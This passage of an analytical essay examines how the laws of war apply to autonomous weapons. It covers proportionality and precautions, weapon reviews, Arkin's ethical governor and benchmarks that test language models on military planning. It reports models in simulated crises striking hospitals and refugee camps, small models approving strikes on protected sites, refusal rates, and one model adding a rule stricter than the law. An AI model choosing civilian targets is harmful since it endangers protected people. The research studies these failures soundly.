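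The armies may have set different figures even if they understood the law the same way. A cut-off of zero may be a political choice to show more restraint than the law requires, and a senior commander may be worth more as a target than a machine-gun post. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, rejects the claim that using such a value is itself a war crime, because critics overlook the state of mind that the International Criminal Court's statute requires. But a strike below the cut-off can still be unlawful if the target is nearly worthless.

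Officials sometimes cite a ratio instead. *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (JURIST, 2025) recounts that in December 2023 an Israeli military spokesman called a ratio of two Palestinian civilians killed for every Hamas fighter "tremendously positive". The article acknowledges that he may have meant the proportionality of the whole war, which is a separate legal question. The rule in Article 51 applies to each attack, so an army could keep the overall ratio low while some of its attacks were plainly excessive.

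A larger war might raise the numbers again. Modirzadeh (2025) describes an effort among military lawyers to prepare the law of armed conflict for large-scale combat. Its proponents accept the law but do not want it interpreted in ways they think would unduly limit commanders who might be fighting for their country's survival. If they succeed, the same treaty text could be read to permit many more deaths in such a war than in the campaign against ISIS.

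### Encoding the clear cases

Defenders of the rule can answer that competent people agree about extreme cases and that the rule was never meant for close calculations. A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing campaign argued this in 2000. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh the same attack differently, and that two commanders with different backgrounds might too. But it expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate. The Galić judges considered one such case, the shelling of a football match in Sarajevo. Although many soldiers were present, the judges found an attack on a crowd of about 200 people, including numerous children, clearly disproportionate.

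The reply is correct, and engineers can use it. Suppose every lawyer an army consults would accept one civilian death to destroy a lorry full of ammunition, and all of them would reject fifty. Engineers could then program the weapon to strike if the estimated number of civilian deaths is at most one and to hold fire if it is fifty or more. They would still have to decide what the weapon should do when the estimate is between two and forty-nine.

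Holding fire throughout that range would satisfy all the lawyers but would mean passing up some lawful targets. The limits would also apply only while the lorry's value stayed roughly the same. If it is about to resupply guns that are shelling a trapped battalion, some of the lawyers who would have refused ten deaths may accept them. There is also no agreed set of answers from which a machine could learn the limits. Persi Paoli and colleagues deliberately attached no legal conclusions to their scenarios.

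The legal scholar Luigi Daniele has proposed a reading of the proportionality rule that would be easier to program. As Sari describes it, civilian harm is "incidental" only if it is the lesser effect of an attack. An attack expected to affect at least as many civilians and civilian objects as military objectives would then be indiscriminate. A computer with good estimates could apply this test by counting, without any weighing. But Sari argues that "incidental" means an unwanted consequence of an attack on a military objective and implies no ratio, and that Daniele's reading contradicts what states do. An order that permits twenty deaths in a strike on a single target is hard to reconcile with Daniele's reading. A government could adopt his limit as policy, but could not claim that other states had already agreed to it.

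The easiest limit to encode is one that allows almost no expected civilian harm. A loitering weapon can hold fire whenever it detects a person or a civilian vehicle within the reach of its warhead. The ICRC would go further and restrict autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Both limits avoid weighing civilian harm against military advantage. They are also much stricter than the proportionality rule, so a tank crew could protect itself by parking beside a bus.

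A ship's missile defence needs a different default. Suppose a missile is approaching a warship with 200 sailors on board, and fragments from an interception might hit a fishing boat carrying two people. Most lawyers would probably allow the ship's gun to fire, so the navy could program that verdict in advance. Even in this easy case, the verdict depends on counting the sailors' lives as military advantage. The navy would also still have to decide what the gun should do if the fragments would fall on a crowded ferry.

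## What must be settled before the weapon is switched on?

The navy has to decide how its gun should treat the crowded ferry before any missile appears, because nobody will have time to decide afterwards. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack, covers much of this advance work. Its duties suit an attacker who can keep checking a target and change plans until the last moment. The user of an autonomous weapon has to perform most of them before activation, or find a way to keep performing them while the weapon searches.

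### The duties in Article 57

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains this as a duty of effort rather than result. Commanders do not need to own advanced reconnaissance equipment, but they must use the best means reasonably available and may not attack on mere suspicion. If time passes between the plan and the attack, they must update their information. A commander who surveyed the ten-kilometre square at dawn and activates the loitering weapon at noon is relying on information that is already hours old and will be two hours older by the end of the weapon's search.

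The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which SIPRI quotes, says commanders should seek more information even if they have only slight doubt. A commander can send another reconnaissance flight, but the weapon can only look again, hold fire or refer the question to an operator. Its designers have to choose which of these it does.

Attackers must choose means that spare civilians and call off attacks that prove unlawful. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". The user of the loitering weapon does not know where it will strike, so a warning would have to cover the whole square for two hours, and it would also alert the tank crews. Warnings have fewer drawbacks when a weapon guards a fixed place. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019)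 suggests warning civilian air traffic near a system that shoots down incoming projectiles.

The duty of "constant care" is vaguer than these duties but applies more widely. Quéguiner points out that it covers all military operations, including troop movements before any fighting, whereas the others apply only to attacks.

### What is feasible?

States have defined "feasible" in three protocols to the Weapons Convention, two on mines and one on incendiary weapons. Feasible precautions are those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. The definition is widely accepted, but it is a general standard with nothing an engineer can measure. The ICRC's online casebook lists some of the factors, including what alternatives the attacker has and whether the army needs to save certain weapons for later attacks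 that are more important or more dangerous to civilians.

This definition seems to contain a loophole. If a commander launches a weapon that has no radio link, recalling it is not feasible because nobody can. The ICRC rejects this reasoning and holds that commanders must also consider precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If an autonomous weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, or makes a warning impossible, the commander may have to use a non-autonomous one instead. This argument is strong because it follows from the duty to choose less harmful means, which is also part of customary law, but a commander can still reply that no better weapon was available.

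### One activation, many strikes

Under Article 49 of the Protocol, any act of violence against the enemy, even in defence, is an attack. Suppose a commander activates the loitering weapon at noon, and it hits tanks at 12.10, 13.00 and 13.50. The definition does not settle whether that is one attack or three, or whether the first began at noon or at 12.10. The answers matter because every new attack requires a new legal assessment and new precautions.

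Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, examines the problem in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024). In an example from the Asser Institute (2024), a commander activates a weapon at noon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander uses it again, against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots.

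| What counts as one attack | Attacks in the example | What this demands |
|---|---|---|
| Each shot | 13 | A new human judgement before every shot |
| Each target | 8 | A judgement about every target |
| Strikes close together in time and space | 5 | A judgement about each cluster of strikes |
| Each activation | 2 | One judgement at the start |

If a person must judge each attack separately just before it happens, the first reading rules out autonomous weapons altogether, while the last lets a single judgement cover hours of strikes. Kwik prefers the third reading, which presumably counts five attacks: one on the platoon, because its tanks stood together, and one on each of the four tanks that stood apart. How the strikes are grouped determines how often the commander must verify targets or consider cancelling. But Kwik makes closeness depend on context, so an engineer still has no distance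 in metres or interval in minutes to program.

The ICRC treats the strike on each target as a separate attack, but it holds that every attack begins when the weapon is activated. The three strikes on tanks are then three attacks that all began at noon, and the user must have judged each of them by then. The ICRC argues that people have to make the legal assessments, and that activation is the last point at which they can be sure of making them. It also cites the 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

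The United States argues that the rules govern attacks "rather than the firing or activation of weapon systems as such". A single shot may be only part of an attack, and activating a weapon may not be an attack at all. The US paper describes a commander who lays anti-tank mines in a mountain pass in case enemy tanks come. If no tanks come, it would be odd to say the commander attacked anyone.

The American reading fits ordinary language better, but if the attack begins only when a tank arrives, the duty to verify the target also begins then, when there may be nobody there to perform it. The duty of constant care would still apply beforehand, but it is less specific. In practice the gap is narrower, because the United States also recommends warnings, monitoring and self-destruction for weapons used in this way.

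### Who has to cancel?

Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on those who plan or decide on an attack, but its cancellation clause provides that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" without specifying who must do so. SIPRI reports that several states infer from the duty to cancel or suspend that a person must be involved while the weapon applies force. The chair's summary of the expert group's talks, CCW GGE (2019), also records a view that human judgement must come close in time to the attack to be meaningful.

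Germany, by contrast, argued in 2020 that people need not have physical control at all times if they have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon will act foreseeably and lawfully, and that a weapon may deactivate itself where necessary.

The two readings require different machines. Suppose a bus stops beside a tank. Under the first reading, the weapon needs a camera, a reliable link and enough time before each strike for an operator to notice the bus and call off the strike. Under the German reading, it could have a sensor that detects large vehicles within reach of the warhead. The operator would also notice the tank crew climbing out with their hands up, whereas the sensor would react only to what its designers had foreseen. But the sensor would keep working if the enemy jammed the link.

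It is hard to insist that a person must be able to stop every strike, because some existing weapons fire too quickly. A crew can switch off a tank's active protection system between shots, but nobody can stop a shot fired half a millisecond after detection. A more workable reading would require people to be able to end the weapon's operation, and to stop single strikes where time allows. In its 2017 paper, the United States accepts that it might be feasible, depending on the situation, to monitor a weapon and stop it if circumstances change.

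The ICRC wants users to be able to supervise a weapon and deactivate it in time. It holds that neither a self-deactivation mechanism nor instructions issued in advance fulfil the duty to take precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel an attack continues while the attack is under way. This counts against replacing supervision entirely with an advance control directive of the kind Devitt proposes. But the ICRC accepts that supervision is sometimes not feasible, and would then require the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself.

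Experts at a 2022 SIPRI workshop also disagreed about fail-safes, the built-in mechanisms that stop a weapon when something goes wrong. Some thought the duty to cancel obliges states to develop weapons that people can stop. Others saw fail-safes only as features for a commander to consider when choosing a weapon. On the second view, an army could sometimes lawfully use a weapon that nobody can stop.

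### Limits on the loitering weapon

Participants at the same workshop thought a user should know what the weapon might strike, what will trigger or prevent a strike, how its surroundings affect it, how and when people can intervene, what affects whether the attack is lawful, and how the weapon might fail. Nobody can know all this about an unlimited mission, so designers and commanders have to restrict the weapon until there are few enough possible outcomes to assess.

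| Limit | What the duties imply | What the user still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Only objects likely to remain lawful targets until the strike | Which vehicles, and how closely they must match the profile |
| Area | No larger than the user can assess | The ten kilometres |
| Duration | No longer than the assessment stays reliable | The two hours |
| Number of strikes | No more than the user has judged lawful, alone and together | The maximum |
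| Stop command | A way to call off the attack where feasible | How quickly an operator must be able to react |
| Self-deactivation | An end to the search once its purpose has gone | The time, and what happens if the link fails |

These limits do not all have the same support. SIPRI reports that states generally agree that a user must restrict the area, but it lists the limit on duration as a proposal. The ICRC derives the whole list from existing law. The United States suggests that the area itself could be a military objective, with the commander using the weapon to keep enemy forces out of it. That could work for a mountain pass, but hardly for a hundred square kilometres of farmland and roads. Even in the pass, civilians would keep their protection.

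A simple model shows how much the figures matter. Suppose something that could make a strike unlawful, such as a bus stopping beside a tank or a crew surrendering, happens on average once an hour in every 100 square kilometres. If these events are independent and happen at a steady rate, the chance of at least one during a mission is

1 − e^(−0.01 × *A* × *T*),

where *A* is the area in square kilometres and *T* the time in hours. For the whole square and two hours, the chance is about 86%. If the commander halves each side of the square and cuts the time to half an hour, it falls to about 12%. Most of these events would not lead to an unlawful strike, since the weapon would also have to find that tank and fail to notice the change. The duties clearly favour the smaller mission if it can achieve the same purpose, but they do not indicate whether 12% is low enough.

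These preparations also affect how lawyers will judge a strike that goes wrong. SIPRI found that states seem to agree that an unintended strike does not violate IHL if nobody intended or foresaw the fault and the user had taken due care, but they have not agreed on how much care is due. If a bus passenger were killed in the fifth hour, a commander who had set no time limit would find it harder to argue that the death was an accident.

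### Could precautions require an autonomous weapon?

The duty to choose less harmful means could also favour using autonomous weapons. In its paper, the United States describes a hypothetical system that targets enemy forces entering an area and distinguishes them from civilians better than a marked minefield or artillery fire would. It argues that using such a system might be "an additional precaution that should be taken". Two years earlier, it had denied that states must use "smart" weapons whenever they are available. The two statements are compatible because what is feasible varies. An army with twenty precise missiles may need to keep them for targets in a city and use ordinary shells in open country.

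Suppose a commander expects artillery to kill six civilians, an autonomous weapon to kill two, and a remotely piloted drone to kill one, all with the same military result. The drone is the right choice, so killing fewer civilians than artillery is not enough to establish a duty to use the autonomous weapon. If the enemy is jamming the drone's radio link, the autonomous weapon becomes the least harmful option, and a commander who has one to spare would need a good reason to fire the artillery instead. But the commander does not have to attack, and two civilian deaths may still be excessive.

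The American claim is therefore correct, but it applies to any weapon that causes less harm. The ICRC uses the same rule to argue that commanders may have to avoid autonomous weapons. The claim also depends on evidence from similar conditions. Landing within a metre of the aim point does not help civilians if the missile's computer has selected their truck as the target. The rule governs the choice among available weapons but does not clearly oblige a state to buy better ones.

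### Weapons that nobody can predict

Customary law bans some weapons whatever precautions the user takes. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as IHL requires. The ICRC asks whether an army can use the weapon lawfully in all its normal or expected circumstances. The United States asks whether lawful use is possible "under any set of circumstances and in particular the intended concept of employment". A weapon that strikes anything warm might pass the American test if its makers intended it only for empty desert, but it would fail the ICRC's test if the army also expected to use it in towns.

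SIPRI's workshop participants agreed that the law prohibits weapons that are "predictably unpredictable", such as one that targets everything that moves. They disagreed about what a user has to predict. Some thought the user only needs to know what kind of target the weapon will strike and in what area, which is also the American view. Others thought the user must know when and where it will strike.

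Weapons that keep learning after activation are the hardest case. Several participants considered them indiscriminate however an army uses them, because they may no longer behave as they did in testing. A few replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable if the army had tested and reviewed that capability beforehand. The ICRC considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature if its functioning can change during an attack. It has the same concern about complex swarms, whose behaviour users can predict only as a range of probabilities.

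The user of a weapon that has changed itself may have no reliable figures for how it will behave. This is a more serious problem than probability alone, since gunners also know only roughly where a shell will land, but they do know how widely shells scatter. A model that stops learning before deployment is easier to defend, because testers can measure its behaviour even if they cannot explain how it works.

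The ICRC would still prohibit a weapon whose effects its users cannot sufficiently explain. Existing law does not clearly require such an explanation. To direct a weapon and limit its effects, users have to predict what it will do, and good test results may be enough for that. The ICRC's best reply is that enemies will try to deceive the weapon in ways no test covered, and that users who do not understand its sensors and software cannot foresee how it will respond.

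### Reviewing new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". For an autonomous weapon, this review is the main opportunity to decide which limits to build in and which to leave to the commander. Reviewers can approve a weapon for use against ships at sea and reject it for use in towns, although they cannot judge every future attack.

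It is less clear whether states outside the Protocol must conduct reviews. The United States says Article 36 does not bind it and calls reviews a "best practice". Pentagon policy nevertheless requires lawyers to review certain autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The ICRC calls reviews critical for every state, whether or not it has joined the Protocol. The practical argument for this is good, because an army that has not examined a weapon can hardly know whether it may lawfully use it. But that does not prove a separate duty under customary law, and Türkiye's statement of September 2026 shows that at least one military power does not accept one.

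Software makes it harder to say when a review is finished. The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again after any change that alters its function or effects, including a change the weapon makes itself through machine learning. The United States' *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, also recommends reviewing modified weapons, but only as good practice. On the ICRC's view, a weapon that adjusts its target profile every night would need a new review each day. Armies can avoid this by freezing the software between reviews, but that also leaves in place any fault that an update would have corrected.

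Article 36 does not require a state to publish its review or let outsiders check it. Two states could therefore review the same loitering weapon, approve it for different areas and lengths of time, and never learn that they had disagreed.

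## How well have machines applied the law so far?

Armies rarely publish their weapon reviews, so most public evidence on whether machines can apply the law comes from university prototypes and tests. Early researchers wrote legal rules into software by hand. More recent studies have given legal problems and simulated wars to language models, the AI systems that power chatbots. In both cases, someone has to decide the right answers before anyone can measure how often a machine reaches them.

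### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, hoped that robots might one day treat people in battle more humanely than soldiers do. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presented a prototype meant to keep an armed robot within the laws of war. The prototype is named after the governor that keeps a steam engine from running dangerously fast.

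The governor sits between the software that proposes a strike and the weapon that would carry it out. Programmers write the laws of war and the rules of engagement (an army's own orders on when its forces may use force) as a list of constraints. Some constraints forbid a strike, for example near a protected building. Others call for one, for example against a certain kind of vehicle inside a set area. A strike is permissible only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one order calls for it. If *P* is the set of permissible strikes and *s* is the strike that the software proposes, the governor's output is

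*g*(*s*) = *s* if *s* is in *P*, and no strike otherwise.

Arkin and colleagues explain that when the governor blocks a strike, it warns the operator about the constraint at issue and notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan. If the governor allows a strike, the prototype compares the available weapons, aim points and firing positions to find a combination that should destroy the target with the least civilian damage.

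In one simulated demonstration, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The case resembled an American decision in 2006 not to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a cemetery in Afghanistan. The governor withheld the strike because its constraints protected the cemetery. That protection came more from the rules of engagement than from IHL, since fighters in a cemetery remain lawful targets.

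The prototype left the hardest questions to people. The simulation supplied the target's identity and the locations of protected buildings, but people had to set each target's military importance and the civilian damage that this importance could justify. In the proportionality formula, *H* > *t* × *w* × *A*, the governor could estimate the harm *H*, but people had to provide *t*, *w* and *A*.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, objected that no robot could reliably tell a civilian from a fighter, and that the law does not define a civilian precisely enough for programmers to code the definition. In a 2012 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, he also distinguished two problems of proportionality. The easy one is choosing the weapon and aim point that do the least civilian damage, and the hard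 one is deciding whether the attack is worth that damage.

Arkin's prototype, the "ethical governor", tackled the easy part of applying the law. It works best for prohibitions that people can state exactly, such as a list of buildings that nobody may hit. The hard part is deciding how much civilian harm a target can justify. Better sensors have weakened Sharkey's objection that machines struggle to tell fighters from civilians, but they do not help with this decision, because experts who have the same facts still disagree about it.

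### What came after the governor

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a prototype they built to advise on responsibility before a mission. They also examine the consequences of letting operators override the governor. The governor's veto remains intact if operators can only stop strikes it would allow, but becomes advisory if they can also order strikes it has blocked.

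Later, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner argued in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that such safeguards are also needed outside war, in robots that look after elderly people and children.

American defence agencies have been buying language models for military planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several such projects. They include Defense Llama, which Scale AI adapted from Meta's Llama model, and Thunderforge, a planning and wargaming system for American commands in Europe and the Pacific.

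These systems advise staff officers and do not steer munitions. But if an officer used one to draft the target list for a loitering weapon, the system's legal mistakes could end up in the weapon's instructions.

### Ninety simulated crises

Drinkall tested how three models choose targets when nobody asks them a legal question directly. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six countries in an air war. On each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the South China Sea.

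Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as railway stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall counted a simulation as breaching distinction if any of the six countries struck a civilian target.

| Model | Simulations with a breach | Civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |
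| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |

The breach rates look alarming partly because each simulation contains so many choices. Six countries choosing three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices, so even Llama chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. But the strikes were concentrated in some of the simulations. Gemini averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation over 30 simulations, and all 27 strikes occurred in five of them. Llama's roughly 104 occurred in 20. Both models therefore averaged about five civilian strikes in each simulation that had any. A model that seldom attacks civilians may still do so repeatedly once a crisis has gone wrong, which would matter for a weapon that makes many decisions in one mission.

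Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target a casualty figure, averaged from three real attacks on that kind of target. A railway station counted as 30 casualties and a hospital as 210. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models moved towards more harmful targets as the crisis continued. These figures don't show whether the strikes were disproportionate, because Drinkall did not assign the targets any military value.

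Drinkall also set the legal status of every target before the simulation began. He labelled a commercial airport as civilian, although a real one can become a military objective if the enemy plans to fly combat aircraft from it. The labels for refugee camps and hospitals are much less controversial, and a model that targets them without any military reason has clearly failed.

Drinkall also acknowledges that half the options were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that no human players faced the same crises for comparison. All three models are now old.

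### Historical battles graded by checklist

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries and places and discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised. Each model took the role of a commander and wrote a plan. Three language models then graded the plans by majority vote, using checklists that three experts in military law had drawn up from the legal principles.

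| Models | Legally compliant decisions | Legal constraints that the models identified | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% to 92.0% | 82.5% to 90.4% | 8.1% to 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% to 82.2% | 70.1% to 78.3% | 2.9% to 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Phi-3 Mini, Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% to 38.5% | 25.4% to 30.2% | 0.7% to 1.5% |

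Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19% and restricted weapons 11%. The strongest models mostly made subtle mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when balancing several objectives. The smallest models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them.

Li and colleagues conclude that models usually break the law because they fail to identify that a rule applies. The models that identified more constraints did comply more often, but a stronger model would probably do better at both tasks. An experiment on five of the models gives better evidence, because their compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average when they reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues suggest a simple version of this remedy, which is to instruct the model to list three critical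 legal constraints before recommending a plan.

A model's refusal to answer was a poor sign that it understood the law. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, even though the violence was similar.

The results for small models matter most for weapons. A loitering weapon cannot reach a large model in a distant data centre if the enemy jams its radio link, so any legal reasoning has to run on board. Li and colleagues ran the three smallest models on a gaming laptop, first at full precision and then compressed. At the strongest compression, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. The models took between 17 and 31 seconds on average to produce a decision, far beyond the researchers' tactical limit of five seconds. Smaller models will improve, but an active protection system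 on a tank has to react in thousandths of a second.

Models also struggled with uncertainty. Li and colleagues replaced some of the facts with conflicting reports and scored the models' plans for tactical quality. With 40% of the facts in conflict, the score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the others instead of becoming more cautious. The score does not measure legality, but ignoring conflicting reports is dangerous when verifying targets. An officer who receives two conflicting reports about a building should seek more information or hold fire.

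One scenario, modelled on a 2008 battle in Chad's capital, shows how a plan can sound lawful without being safe. Rebels hold a tall building 30 metres from a maternity hospital that shelters more than 800 people. The plan DeepSeek-V3.2 generated cited proportionality and barred tanks from firing explosive shells at the building, but it also called for snipers to shoot the fuel cans on rebel vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that this could set off fuel and ammunition beside the hospital.

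The same plan barred the snipers from firing on anyone merely carrying a weapon, because some of the rebels were children. The researchers criticised the rule, saying it would paralyse exhausted troops. IHL does not require soldiers to wait for a hostile act before they fire on enemy fighters, so the model's rule was stricter than the law. Whether that counts as a fault depends on the examiner's criteria.

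### Can the graders apply the law?

WARBENCH also uses language models as graders. Li and colleagues checked five possible graders against human experts on 27 scenarios. The graders matched the experts 88.9% of the time on average when they used the checklists, but only 71.1% of the time when they relied on their own legal judgement. The models therefore followed a lawyer's checklist better than they judged legality unaided, and a staff officer might also want to use a model with a checklist.

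The graders missed unlawful decisions more often than they marked lawful ones as unlawful. The published percentages imply that the experts considered 13 of the 27 decisions compliant and 14 unlawful. The five graders were wrong in four of their 65 judgements on compliant decisions (about 6%) and 11 of their 70 judgements on unlawful ones (about 16%). If the same pattern held in the full test, the scores of the three smallest models would be too high, because most of their decisions were unlawful and the graders would have missed some of them. The scores of the six larger models would be slightly too low, because they made few unlawful decisions that the graders could miss and many lawful ones that the graders could mark as unlawful. Majority voting corrects these errors only when the graders do not make the same ones, and 27 scenarios are too few to measure the error rates precisely.

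The three models that graded the full test (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also tested themselves. The first two scored highest overall, and DeepSeek scored highest among the large open models. This may be because Li and colleagues chose strong models as graders, but models may also favour plans with reasoning similar to their own.

Li and colleagues tested the models in January and February 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. The newer models would probably notice more of the hospitals and other protected sites, so the best of them can likely do better than 92%. But stronger models cannot settle a question on which the experts who write the checklist disagree.

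### Whose answers count as correct?

A multiple-choice exam avoids unreliable graders by setting the correct answers in advance. *ARMOR 2025* contains 519 questions, each with three options, so random guessing would score about 33%. In its published results, models scored from 81.1% (Mistral 7B) to 95.4% (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0). Nine models came within two points of the top score, so the exam can barely separate strong models any more.

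All the answers come from American documents: the Law of War Manual, a Marine Corps course text on the rules of engagement, and the Joint Ethics Regulation. Some questions have little to do with combat, such as one about how quickly an ethics official must reply to a query about a general's financial disclosure. Language models drafted the questions, and people checked that the source text supported the chosen answer.

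For a subset of questions, several reviewers worked independently from the same documents, and the developers removed any question on which they disagreed. This is sensible for a fair exam, but it also removes some of the questions on which the law is least clear. Agreement on the remaining questions shows that the American text is clear, but not that lawyers elsewhere accept it.

For example, when two targets are equally useful, a British answer key would require the commander to pick the one that endangers civilians less, while an American key might not. If British and American lawyers agreed on 85 questions out of 100, the same answers from a model that followed the American manual perfectly would score 100% with an American key and 85% with a British one.

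| Test | Who decided what was correct | Basis for the answers | Evidence that experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinkall | Drinkall, by labelling each target | General principles of IHL | None, and no claim that the answers are objectively correct |
| Li and colleagues | Three unnamed experts in military law | Legal principles and past cases | No figure for how often the three agreed |
| *ARMOR 2025* | Language models and human reviewers | American military documents | Reviewers checked a subset, and the developers removed disputed questions |

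None of the tests establishes that lawyers from different countries would give the same scores, so low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A model that sends aircraft to attack a refugee camp has failed under every army's reading of the law. A model that scores 95% may understand the law well, or it may have learned one government's version of it.

Armies might still want such a model, because an American commander needs advice that follows the American manual and a British commander needs advice that follows the Protocol. *ARMOR 2025* suggests training small models on its questions to flag violations in larger models' plans. This would revive Arkin's governor, with a trained model in place of hand-written constraints. But an allied army that bought the checker would also be adopting the American interpretation of the law.

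### Forty-three scenarios without answers

In July 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, launched the scenario compendium by Persi Paoli and colleagues, which contains 43 fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. Twenty-nine take place in a war between two states, Alpha and Beta, and fourteen in a later conflict between Alpha and an armed group. Each comes with a list of legal questions, but UNIDIR stressed in its launch statement, *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), that the compendium "does not provide answers".

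Persi Paoli and colleagues describe two ways governments can use a scenario. A government can take an existing weapon and ask whether using it in that situation would be lawful. Or it can start from the mission and work out how accurate a weapon's sensors would have to be, or when a person would have to be able to stop the weapon. Users add their own military doctrine and rules of engagement, and whoever runs the exercise must not steer them towards a conclusion.

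In one scenario, Alpha wants to destroy a Beta supply convoy before it reaches troops defending a city. The convoy includes two armoured escorts, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial trucks. One commercial truck carries special munitions or air-defence parts, but Alpha does not know which. Civilians are driving on the same narrow road in the dark. Alpha would like to attack at a canal bridge because the convoy will soon enter a more populated area and thickening cloud will soon make Alpha's sensors less reliable. Its forces may attack only vehicles they have positively identified as military objectives.

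Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what the weapon would classify as a target. The armoured escorts and military trucks are military objectives by nature, so an engineer could write a target profile for them. The truck carrying the munitions is a military objective only because of its cargo, which the weapon's sensors may not be able to detect. If it is one of eight similar commercial trucks near the bridge, and the weapon has no other information, a strike on any one of them has a one in eight chance of hitting the munitions, which no competent lawyer would call positive identification.

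The case becomes harder if the intelligence improves. Suppose one truck is riding low and staying close behind an escort, so Alpha's analysts estimate a 70% chance that it carries the munitions. Neither Britain's "substantial doubt" test nor the American presumption of protection settles whether 70% is enough to justify an attack.

Another question in the compendium is whether the weapon could confirm, just before the strike, that the expected civilian harm is still not excessive. Suppose an explosion at the bridge would probably kill four people in passing cars. A weapon with good sensors could count the cars again as it approached, but it could not work out how much the cargo matters to Beta's air defences, let alone whether destroying it justified four deaths. Damage to the bridge might also cut villages off from food or medical care, harm that counts more fully under the ICRC's approach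 than under the American manual.

Alpha may be able to block the road instead of attacking the convoy. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask users to compare the military advantage of destroying the convoy with that of denying Beta the road. If the road is itself a military objective, and blocking an empty stretch of it would delay the supplies just as well, British and American lawyers could again disagree about whether Alpha has to block the road instead.

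If Alpha loses contact with the weapon, states that want a person to be able to cancel each attack would expect it to hold fire. Germany's standard of "sufficient assurance" might let it carry on, but that assurance would be hard to obtain with civilian cars moving on and off the bridge.

A cautious designer could still limit the weapon to attacks that lawyers on all sides would probably accept. It would attack only the two armoured escorts, and only before they reach the bridge and while no other vehicle is within range of the blast. But the munitions would probably get through, and Alpha's mission is to destroy the whole convoy.

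Persi Paoli and colleagues also let users change the facts. The convoy scenario has seven variables, including the quality of the intelligence and the density of civilian traffic, each with a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain setting. That makes 2,187 combinations, although some would be inconsistent. If Alpha has identified the right truck and the road is otherwise empty, most lawyers would allow the strike. If it cannot tell the trucks apart and the bridge is full of cars, most would forbid a strike on any commercial truck. An examiner could write an answer key for both cases. When reports about the truck conflict and the traffic keeps changing, the examiner would often have to choose one reading of the law to write one.

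Governments could use the scenarios to find out where such a choice is necessary. Lawyers from several countries could answer the questions separately, then compare their answers. Researchers could then mark a model's answer right or wrong where the lawyers agreed, and record which lawyers' reading the model's answer matched where they disagreed.

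## What did states agree on in Geneva in 2026?

UNIDIR's scenarios leave governments to choose between interpretations of the law. The parties to the CCW could have made some of those choices together in the talks that ended in Geneva on 4 September 2026. Their expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument by consensus, but only after deleting several of the provisions that engineers could most easily have built into a weapon.

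### Twelve years of talks

The parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The meetings began in 2014, and in 2017 the parties replaced them with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains.

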